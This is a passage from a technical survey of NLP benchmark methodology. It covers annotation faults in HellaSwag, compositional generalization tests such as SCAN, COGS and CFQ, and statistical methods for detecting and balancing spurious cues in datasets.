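But the scoring method changed along with the sentences. For the original items, Gevers and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the rest of the sentence after each option. For the rewritten items, they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, which also depend on how common each word is. The scoring method can change results a lot on this dataset. Gevers and colleagues measured 66% for Gemma 2 27B on the original items, while its developers had reported 83.7%. So the drop after rewriting is only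 limited evidence that the models had relied on the old wording.

HellaSwag is more flawed, although developers still reported scores on it for new open models in 2025, such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for faults in all 10,042 validation questions. On a sample of its judgements, Gemini agreed with two people about as much as they agreed with each other.

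| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Language errors in the context | 30.9% |
| Language errors in the right ending | 24.1% |
| Language errors in at least one wrong ending | 68.6% |
| An implausible wrong ending | 85.1% |
| More than one acceptable ending | 8.0% |
| Another ending better than the official one | 1.1% |

Many of the faults come from GPT's endings, which were good enough to confuse BERT in 2019 but are easy for newer models to recognise. One wrong ending recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats", which a model can reject without the question.

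Chizhov and colleagues confirmed this by removing the context from the questions. Across ten models, about 68% of the answers stayed the same. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a model may choose the same ending for a good reason with the context and by a lucky guess without it. Accuracy is more informative. When Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, could compare all four endings, it scored about 92% with the context and about 70% without it. Random guessing would score 25%, so the endings alone accounted for most of the model's improvement over chance.

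BERT scored 74.8% on SWAG without the context, which was one of the main reasons for building HellaSwag. Qwen scored close to that on HellaSwag without training on its endings.

WinoGrande passes this check, though only because its options are single words or names. Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8%, which is chance, when given only the options. With the full sentence it scored 58.9%, well below what other researchers have measured for older models of similar size. Chizhov and colleagues also found language errors in 39% of WinoGrande's sentences. They still consider HellaSwag useful as a rough signal during development, alongside other tests, but not as a measure of commonsense reasoning.

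## New combinations of familiar parts

AFLite and similar filters control which items go into a test. Researchers can instead control how the test differs from the training data, so that every word is familiar but the combinations are new. A model that has only memorized phrases will fail such a test, but one that has learned what the parts mean and how they combine can succeed. Ettinger and colleagues did this by keeping the noun-verb pairs in their test questions out of the training data. Other researchers have built whole datasets around this approach.

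### SCAN and COGS

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN to test for the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, such as when a person who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean also knows what "jump twice" means. SCAN pairs 20,910 simple commands with the actions that carry them out. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, since "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. A model must produce the whole sequence correctly, so guessing almost never works.

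Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch and divided the commands between training and test in several ways. The last column gives the accuracy of the best network for each split:

| Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only on its own, other actions in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
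| "Jump" only on its own, other actions in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The random split is easy because the test commands consist of large familiar pieces. Even when Lake and Baroni trained a network on only 2% of the commands, every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred in the training data, eight times on average. The network therefore mostly had to join two halves that were already in its training data.

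The difference between "turn left" and "jump" shows how much the details of a split matter. The action LTURN also occurs in the output for commands such as "walk left", so the training data contained it in many combinations. The action JUMP occurred only as the response to "jump" on its own. In one network's internal vectors, "run" was close to "look", with a cosine of 0.73, but the nearest command to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. Lake and Baroni concede that the network may have lacked evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They then added combinations with "jump" to the training data. The network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right after eight were added, and 88.4% after 32. It could learn the pattern, but it needed many more examples than someone applying a rule would.

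Networks also have trouble ending long sequences at the right point. When Lake and Baroni forced the networks to produce the correct number of actions, the best score on the length split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, eliminating about half of that network's failures.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, argue that SCAN doesn't always test the kind of generalization it was designed for. They built a reversed version, NACS, in which a model maps actions back to commands, and found that success on SCAN did not guarantee success on NACS. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) describes a split that avoids testing a model on words it has seen only in isolation. The training data can include "walk left", "walk right" and "jump around left", while the test includes "jump around right", so the model only has to rearrange words it has already seen in combination with others.

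COGS, which Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, uses English sentences instead of commands. The model has to translate each sentence into a formal record of who did what to whom. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, give the example "A hedgehog ate the cake", which becomes

$$\text{cake}(x_4);\ \text{hedgehog}(x_1) \wedge \text{eat.agent}(x_2, x_1) \wedge \text{eat.theme}(x_2, x_4)$$

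The numbers are word positions, counting from zero. In the record, the hedgehog (word 1) is the agent of the eating (word 2) and the cake (word 4) is what it eats. If "hedgehog" occurred only as a subject in training, a sentence such as "the baby liked the hedgehog" would be a new combination of familiar parts.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

Splitting by length or by a single word relies on intuition about what makes a combination new. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a way to measure it. They call the basic building blocks of a dataset atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. A good split should satisfy two conditions:

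- Every atom in the test also occurs in training, and about as often.
- The compounds in the test differ as much as possible from those in training.

Suppose a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test could contain "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The names, verbs and question forms are the same, but the two verbs are swapped.

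To compare two frequency distributions, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient. If $p_k$ is the share of item $k$ in the training data and $q_k$ its share in the test data, the coefficient is

$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with a different $\alpha$ for atoms and compounds:

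$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(P_{\text{atoms}} \,\|\, Q_{\text{atoms}}) \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(P_{\text{compounds}} \,\|\, Q_{\text{compounds}})$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, training and test frequencies count equally. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the training frequency matters little as long as it isn't zero, so compound divergence mainly reflects whether the test compounds occur in training.

A small made-up dataset shows the effect. It has two question forms, "who" and "did", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce". These are the four atoms, and each question combines one form with one verb. The table gives the share of each combination in two possible training sets and in the test set:

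| Combination | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who + direct | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Did + produce | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Who + produce | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Did + direct | 10% | 0% | 40% |

In every column, each form and each verb occurs in half of the questions. Each atom is therefore a quarter of all the atoms, and the atom divergence is zero for both training sets:

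$$D_A = 1 - 4\,(0.25^{0.5} \cdot 0.25^{0.5}) = 0$$

The compound divergences are

$$D_C(A) = 1 - 2\,(0.4^{0.1} \cdot 0.1^{0.9}) - 2\,(0.1^{0.1} \cdot 0.4^{0.9}) \approx 0.07$$

$$D_C(B) = 1 - 2\,(0.5^{0.1} \cdot 0.1^{0.9}) \approx 0.77$$

The proportions in training set A are very different from those in the test, but the set contains every combination, so the divergence is small. Training set B lacks the two combinations that make up 80% of the test.

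### CFQ

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to a dataset they built for it, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model has to translate each question into a query for Freebase, a public database. Placeholders replace the names, so "Was M0 a screenwriter" becomes a query that checks whether M0 is listed as a film writer.

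A program generates the questions from 443 rules, which are the atoms. The compounds are combinations of rules that occur together in a question. The program records every rule it applies, so Keysers and colleagues can count both atoms and compounds. Because larger compounds contain smaller ones, the researchers use weights to avoid counting the same novelty twice.

To make a split, an algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to them in turn. At each step, it picks the question that keeps the two divergences closest to their target values. The hardest splits, called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, have a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

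Older splitting methods produce much lower compound divergence. One method keeps questions with the same pattern together. In the blog post *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, van Zee (2020), one of CFQ's builders, gives the example of "Who directed Movie1" and "Who directed Movie2", which both go into training or both into the test. On CFQ, this method gives a compound divergence of only 0.005, so a test can consist entirely of new patterns and still contain almost no unfamiliar compounds. Splitting by query length gives 0.176.

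Keysers and colleagues trained three types of network from scratch on random splits and on MCD splits of both CFQ and SCAN:

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The networks trained on about 96,000 CFQ questions in both cases, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference. They still scored above 95% on random splits with a tenth of that amount. Accuracy also fell steadily as divergence increased across the intermediate splits. A typical error was to leave something out, as when the best network ignored "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?"

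The MCD splits don't completely separate new combinations from greater length. In CFQ, the training queries were on average 73 to 84% as long as the test queries. But length predicted accuracy poorly across splits, with an $R^2$ of 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for compound divergence.

*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends the method to questions that people wrote. These questions have no list of generating rules, so the atoms and compounds come from the formal query. In a geography dataset, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound.

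### What later models reached

Language models soon did far better with help from examples in the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that they could solve SCAN with eight examples of how to break a command down and 14 of how to translate short commands. The model would split "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", then translate each piece using the earlier ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) adapts this approach to CFQ, where a leaderboard lists its score as 95.0%. Because these prompts include examples of how to take a sentence apart, the results show that the model can follow a method of composition, but not that it would find one unaided.

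Fu and Liu trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without such prompts. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the correct output token by token, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight outputs for each input and receives a reward for the correct ones. The models had some supervised training before reinforcement learning began.

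| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, average of three MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |

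Reinforcement learning helped everywhere, but most of the gains were small. The largest gain was on SCAN's longer sequences. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right actions and the right structure, raised Llama's score there to 23.4%.

Fu and Liu also let Llama try each item several times. On the longer SCAN sequences, the supervised model got 11.0% of items right on its first attempt, and the model trained with the detailed reward got 23.9%. With ten attempts, the two models solved almost the same share of items at least once, 23.8% and 24.4%. Reinforcement learning seems to have made Llama more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without enabling it to solve many new items.

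The remaining errors on this split mainly concern length. With the detailed reward, Llama's outputs contained 98% of the required actions on average and matched the correct structure at 92% of positions, but only 23.4% of the sequences were entirely correct. Llama is pretrained and far larger than the best recurrent network of 2017, yet it scored only slightly higher than that network's 20.8%. On CFQ's MCD splits, by contrast, scores rose from below 20% to about 80%.

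### New sequences that compute old functions

A new combination of familiar parts may not require a model to do anything new. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026) that this can greatly inflate scores. They trained models to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters. One function sorts the letters, and another returns the most frequent letter. Sorting "banana" gives "aaabnn", whose most frequent letter is "a". Taking the most frequent letter first also gives "a", which sorting leaves unchanged. The two sequences always produce the same output, so a model that has learned one can answer correctly for the other without knowing how the functions combine.

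Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition equivalent. More precisely, two sequences $F$ and $F'$ are equivalent over a set of inputs $S$ if

$$F(x) = F'(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in S$$

They measured how much a test depends on this by the share of test sequences that have an equivalent in training:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{test sequences with an equivalent in training}}{\text{all test sequences}}$$

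Most of the experiments used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and these gave the final output directly. On sequences of six functions that had not occurred in training, their accuracy was close to zero when $\delta$ was 0 and between 70% and 80% when $\delta$ was 1.

Partial equivalence matters too. Pruthi and colleagues normally treated two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of 1,000 random strings. When they raised this threshold to 95%, the models scored 84% on a test that supposedly shared no equivalents with the training data. Many test sequences still gave the same output as training sequences for most strings.

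As a further check, they replaced the string functions with random lookup tables, for which no two sequences were equivalent. Models that gave the final output directly scored 0% on new sequences, even those of only two functions. Models that had learned to write out the result of each step did almost perfectly, but they became less accurate when functions appeared in positions that had been rare in training, so they still depended on the training data.

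SCAN contains similar pairs, since "run and walk" and "walk after run" describe the same actions. A random split will often put one in training and the other in the test. The model still has to learn what "after" means, so the overlap helps it less than in the string task, but it has already seen the output sequence in training.

The effect also appeared in a pretrained model. Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to predict the output of computer programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Its accuracy on new programs rose substantially if the training data included other programs for the same task, but only slightly if it didn't. Real programs differ in many ways at once, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause.

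Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, offer a mathematical explanation of why writing out the steps helps. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each of which produces $k$ tokens, and a model has an expected loss of $R_i$ on step $i$. They prove that its expected loss on the whole task satisfies

$$R_{\text{task}} \le c\,k \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

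where $c$ doesn't depend on the number of steps. A model can therefore solve a combination it has never seen if it is good enough at each step and the steps resemble those in training. But the losses add up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

### When nobody knows the training data

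In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the networks from scratch, so they knew everything the networks had seen. A large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and the tester usually doesn't know what that text contains. It may include some of the test items, which is known as test contamination. SCAN and CFQ have been public for years, so their sentences and answers could easily have ended up in training data.

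Removing exact copies would not solve the problem. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) points out that a model that never saw a test item may still have seen the same combination in other text. A split controls only the examples that the tester adds, so "Who produced Inception?" is a new combination for a network trained only on the two example questions above, but probably not for a model trained on much of the web.

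The rise in CFQ scores from below 20% to about 80% therefore has at least two possible explanations. Pretraining may have taught the models to combine familiar parts in new ways, or the pretraining data may have already included many of the combinations. Failures are easier to interpret, since having seen the right answers should not make a model worse. Researchers have tried to rule out prior exposure by inventing words, generating new problems, recombining old questions, or giving up the split between training and test data.

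### Invented words and languages

A newly invented word can't already be in a model's training data. In a small experiment, Lake and Baroni trained a network to translate short English sentences into French, including "I am daxy", with the invented translation "je suis daxiste". The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences that used "daxy" in familiar constructions, such as "he is not daxy". It translated all eight correctly when the word was "tired", which had appeared in 80 constructions during training.

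In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues extended the idea to invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They were testing the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur together. Their prompts described a fictional language's rules in ordinary English, without any examples of the language. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so the most familiar continuation would often be wrong.

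The models tested were GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule, and nearly every rule came in three wordings. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules, most models did. Some outputs exactly matched the answer key for a difficult translation task. However, the models varied widely, and familiar patterns still strongly influenced what they wrote.

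A correct translation into an unfamiliar language is good evidence that a model used the meaning of the instructions, since it had no examples to imitate. A failure is harder to interpret. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the models may often have the necessary knowledge but fall back on more familiar ways of writing. They also present their results as proof that such abilities exist, not as an estimate of how reliable they are. Although the words are new, the instructions are in English, so a model can still draw on what it has learned about how languages work.

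### Problems with adjustable depth

A program can generate so many problems that a model is unlikely to have seen any particular one. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for over five million problems, each with a short description of where things are and a question about it. For example, if Ben is above Anna and Carl is to the right of Ben, the answer to "Where is Carl with respect to Anna?" is "upper-right".

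The program makes each description by taking a random walk on a grid without visiting any point twice. The number of steps, $k$, is the number of statements a model needs to combine. McPheat and colleagues used values of 1 to 10, as well as 20, 50 and 100. They can also change one other aspect at a time:

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Replace direction words with invented ones, explained through examples | Using new words in familiar structures |
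| Use English, Swedish or Hindi, or change the names | Keeping the same answer when only the wording changes |
| Shuffle the sentences | Not relying on the order of the description |
| Add irrelevant sentences | Selecting the information that matters |

The language models tested handled changes of language and names fairly well, but had trouble with longer chains and invented direction words. Longer chains require no new words or rules, so those failures concern length and are what one would expect if small errors accumulate from step to step. Failures with invented direction words are closer to a problem with meaning, because the model has to learn the words from a few examples and then combine them.

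A description with more steps doesn't necessarily require more understanding of sentence structure. If every sentence placed the next point in relation to the previous one, a bag-of-words model could find the answer by counting how often each direction occurs, since the steps add up to the same total in any order. Irrelevant sentences prevent this, as do sentences that describe a step in reverse, such as "Ben is to the left of Carl". A test with long descriptions needs these variations to test composition as well as the ability to add up steps.

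### Recombining existing questions

Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, published a method in May 2026 that makes new questions out of old ones. Their program, LogiHard, takes a multiple-choice question with four options and turns the options into numbered statements. It then writes new options about which statements are true, and the model has to select every correct one. If statement II was the original answer, some of the new options might be:

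| New option | Correct? |
|---|---|
| Only II is true. | Yes |
| I or II is true. | Yes |
| III is not true. | Yes |
| Neither II nor IV is true. | No |

The original answer determines which of the new options are correct, so nobody has to label them. Liu and colleagues applied the method to 539 questions from exams such as the LSAT and the Chinese civil service exam and tested twelve models. The first column of the table shows accuracy on the original exam questions, and the other two show accuracy on difficult questions with and without the transformation:

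| | Original questions | Difficult, unchanged | Difficult, recombined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 82.0% | 69.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 57.5% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1% | 56.8% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 59.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 78.5% | 51.7% | 5.0% |
| People | 84.0% | – | 79.5% |

Shuffling the original options, or replacing the right answer with "none of the above", lowered accuracy by less than 2.5 points. Recombining the options lowered it far more. The same happened with 128 questions from MMLU, where accuracy fell from 89.8% to 42.9%.

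Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since one misjudged option makes the whole answer wrong, just as one error fails a whole contrast set. The comparison with people is also rough, because 30 graduate-level volunteers answered a fixed set of 30 questions in both formats, while an adaptive program chose different questions for each model based on its earlier answers. Still, the volunteers also had to find every correct option, and the change of format hardly affected them.

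Liu and colleagues examined 408 failures. In 89.9% of them, the model went wrong when turning its judgements about the statements into a complete set of options, and in 21.1% it misunderstood the logic. Some failures had both problems. In 58.3% of responses to the recombined questions, the model stopped after selecting one or two correct options, although it had identified others in its written reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training on questions with a single answer.

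LogiHard's method prevents a model from repeating a memorized answer, because that answer no longer appears as an option. But the underlying question is the same, so a model that has memorized that statement II was correct can infer that the other statements were wrong and work out all the new options without reading the original passage. LogiHard tests whether a model can combine statements logically, but a good score would not show that the model had understood them.

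### Estimates that need no split

In April 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed a more radical solution, showing the model every combination and asking it to write down the rules. Because no combinations are held out, it doesn't matter whether the model has seen some of them before.

In their task, a string of four letters determines a pattern in a four-by-four grid. Each letter has two possible values and controls four of the 16 cells. The model receives all $2^4 = 16$ possible strings with their grids, then has to write a Python program that produces the right grid for each string.

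A model that has noticed how the letters work can write a short program with one rule for each value of each letter. A model that hasn't noticed can still write a correct program by listing all 16 examples. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how much information the program has to store. A rule for one value of one letter links one letter to four cells and has size 5, so the eight rules have a total size of 40. An entry for a whole example links four letters to 16 cells and has size 20, so the full list has size 320. Each wrong output adds another 20, because correcting it would require a separate entry. With $L$ for the total, limited to the range from 40 to 320, the score is

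$$\mathcal{C} = 100 \cdot \frac{320 - L}{320 - 40}$$

The compact program scores 100 and the full list scores 0. A program with the eight compact rules and five errors has a total of 140 and scores about 64.

Xu and colleagues tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on 30 versions of each of four layouts. In the easiest layout, each letter controls one row of the grid. In the other three, each letter controls a square block, a column or four random cells.

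| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rules are equally simple in all four layouts, and the 16 examples are always enough to find them. But the models read the grid as text, row by row, so the cells of a column are far apart. Their scores fell as cells that belonged together became more scattered. Low scores could also have different causes. On the random layout, o3-mini usually wrote programs that were correct but stored almost every example separately, while GPT-4o wrote short programs that got nearly all the examples wrong.

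The four models that Xu and colleagues tested could understand and program the random-layout rules, but had trouble finding them in the examples. When given the rules in plain English, the models turned them into correct programs at least 98% of the time.

The score also doesn't measure how well a model handles new combinations. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues showed models eight of the 16 examples and asked them to produce the grids for strings they had not seen. On the block layout, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning got 86.7% of these right, but its programs for the same layout had an average score of only 1.9. It could usually combine the letters correctly even though it rarely wrote a compact rule for doing so.

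## Checking a dataset for remaining cues

Removing some cues from a dataset can leave others in place. SWAG's filter removed the stylistic cues that four simple models could detect, and BERT then learned to use different ones. Builders therefore need to check a finished dataset, but each known check detects only certain kinds of cue.

### A statistical test for single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from a strict assumption. (Gardner also led the work on contrast sets.) They assume that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should help to predict the label. A film review that contains "excellent" is usually positive, but "far from excellent" isn't praise, and a competent reader takes the rest of the sentence into account. If a test is supposed to measure that ability, "excellent" should occur equally often with each label. For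 any feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a word, and a task with $k$ labels, this means

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{k}$$

Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

Even an unbiased dataset will deviate slightly from $1/k$ by chance. To find the words that deviate too much, Gardner and colleagues calculate a z-statistic for each word and label:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

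Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and $p_0$ is $1/k$. Suppose that "excellent" occurs 400 times in a dataset with two labels, and that 60% of those occurrences are in positive reviews. Then

$$z = \frac{0.6 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \cdot 0.5/400}} = \frac{0.1}{0.025} = 4$$

If the word occurred only 25 times, the same 60% would give a z of 1, which often happens by chance.

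A z of 4 would be very strong evidence if the word had been chosen in advance. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and about one of them would reach 4 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level (here 0.01) by the number of words. This raises the threshold to about 5, which a word with a 60% share reaches only after a little over 600 occurrences.

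With balanced labels, ranking words by pointwise mutual information depends only on $\hat{p}$. A word that occurs once gets the highest possible value, so researchers have to choose an arbitrary cutoff for rare words. The z-statistic needs no such cutoff and also detects common words with a slight bias. In SNLI, it flags many more words than the earlier analysis suggested. The words most strongly associated with the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits Gururangan and colleagues' finding that neutral hypotheses often contain phrases that express purpose.

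To find out whether models pick up these biases, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the top 50, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They point out that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

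### How cues arise and what edits do to them

Gardner and colleagues also model how such cues get into a dataset. Imagine an annotator who draws reviews from an unbiased supply. Whenever "excellent" appears in a negative review, the annotator rejects the review with probability $r$ and draws another. Suppose that $r$ is a third and that the annotator draws 480 reviews with the word, half of them positive. The annotator keeps all 240 positive reviews and 160 of the negative ones. This gives 400 reviews, of which 60% are positive, as in the example above. In general,

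$$p(\text{positive} \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The share is 50% without bias and 100% if the annotator rejects every counterexample. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results look similar, not that people work like this.

Collecting more data from the same annotators doesn't remove the cue. The share stays at 60% while the z-statistic grows with the square root of $n$, from 4 at 400 occurrences to 8 at 1,600. Adding annotators helps only if their habits differ. SNLI's workers shared a habit after reading the same example about animals outdoors.

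Because z depends on $n$, the test can only compare datasets fairly if they are the same size. A random quarter of SNLI has far fewer flagged words than the whole, although the same people wrote it. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a random sample of the same size as the baseline when they tested a filter that keeps the items that are ambiguous for a model during training. The filtered items had far fewer flagged words than the sample, so the filter weakened the cues.

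Edits of the kind used in contrast sets can also weaken a cue or reverse it. Suppose that a share $p$ of the reviews with "excellent" are positive, and that an edit keeps the word but reverses the label with probability $s$. The share among the edited reviews is then

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 60% and every edit reverses the label, the new share is 40%, so the cue now predicts the opposite label. If half of the edits reverse the label, the new share is exactly 50%. Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version, assuming that edits affect each word independently. Builders who start with biased data should therefore aim to change the label in about half of the edits for each word.

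The contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb fit this result. For a typical word in the BoolQ questions, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time, and almost none of the words in the edited questions showed a significant bias. The IMDb edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals, probably because an editor making a positive review negative will replace "excellent" with a word like "terrible", so each word still occurs with its usual label. Because human edits don't affect words independently, Gardner and colleagues present their result as a guideline, not a guarantee.

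### The dispute over balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, agree that any single word can mislead a model, but argue that any combination of words can too. They give a toy dataset of four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no word predicts the label. But a model can still memorize the four phrases, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but longer phrases could still predict the label. If dataset builders balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, each text would occur equally often with every label and there would be nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate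 amount of balancing would remove all the misleading cues while keeping enough to learn from.

They also argue that some of these correlations are useful knowledge. Writers leave a lot unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift or that elephants are taller than zebras. A particular story may contain an unwelcome gift or a tiny elephant, but a model that had never learned what is usually true would understand most stories less well.

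Schwartz and Stanovsky's last objection is that balancing never ends, because builders respond to higher scores with stricter filters. The best scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. They would prefer training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model the review "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The model called it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of words like "great" and "surprise".

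The argument about useful knowledge applies mainly to training data. A balanced test set prevents a model from scoring well by relying on the usual case, but it doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend building larger test sets. But their argument about combinations does apply to test sets. The Comparisons dataset, for example, balances every word, but a model can still solve it with a rule about word order and the presence of "less" or "not".

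Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions whether every word that predicts a label is a problem. If people who like pizza write reviews such as "the pizza was excellent", both "pizza" and "excellent" will predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the review positive, but replacing "excellent" with "greasy" does not. In Eisenstein's terms, the label is invariant to the food but not to the adjective. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail on reviews by people who prefer sushi, but relying on "excellent" is safer because hardly anyone uses it to mean something bad.

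Making "excellent" uninformative would also require very strange reviews. Suppose that half of the reviews are positive. A share $a$ of the positive ones state their opinion directly ("was excellent"), and the rest use a negation ("wasn't disappointing"). A share $b$ of the negative ones are direct ("was disappointing"), and the rest say "wasn't excellent". Then

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{excellent}) = \frac{a}{a + (1 - b)}$$

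If 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative reviews are direct, a review with "excellent" is positive 90% of the time. This falls to 50% only if $a = 1-b$, and "wasn't" is uninformative only if $a = b$. Both conditions hold only if $a = b = 1/2$, so half of all reviews must contain a negation. Changing "excellent" to "disappointing" would still reverse the label, so the label can depend on a word that is uninformative on its own.

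Eisenstein concludes that dataset builders should focus on features that predict the label even though changing them would not change it, and that finding these features requires knowledge of the task. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two ways to test a model for errors. Invariance tests change something irrelevant and check that the model's answer stays the same, while sensitivity tests make a small change that should reverse the answer. Contrast sets are mainly sensitivity tests.

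This distinction doesn't settle every case. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct NLI label, yet negation is one of the best-known cues in SNLI. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which do affect the correct label, are the more common kind in language tasks. A model should use them but not rely on them alone. The word test therefore isn't enough to determine which words are a problem, but it gives somebody who knows the task a list of candidates to examine.

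### What partial-input baselines miss

The word test examines one word at a time. A partial-input baseline can detect cues that involve many words, as the hypothesis-only classifiers did on SNLI, but only if those words are all in the part of the item that the model sees. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a dataset to demonstrate this. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the two together reveal the label:

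| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If all nine combinations are equally common, neither code word alone gives any information about the label, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use the code words, and the word test wouldn't detect them. But a model that sees both sentences can learn the table and get every item right without understanding the sentences.

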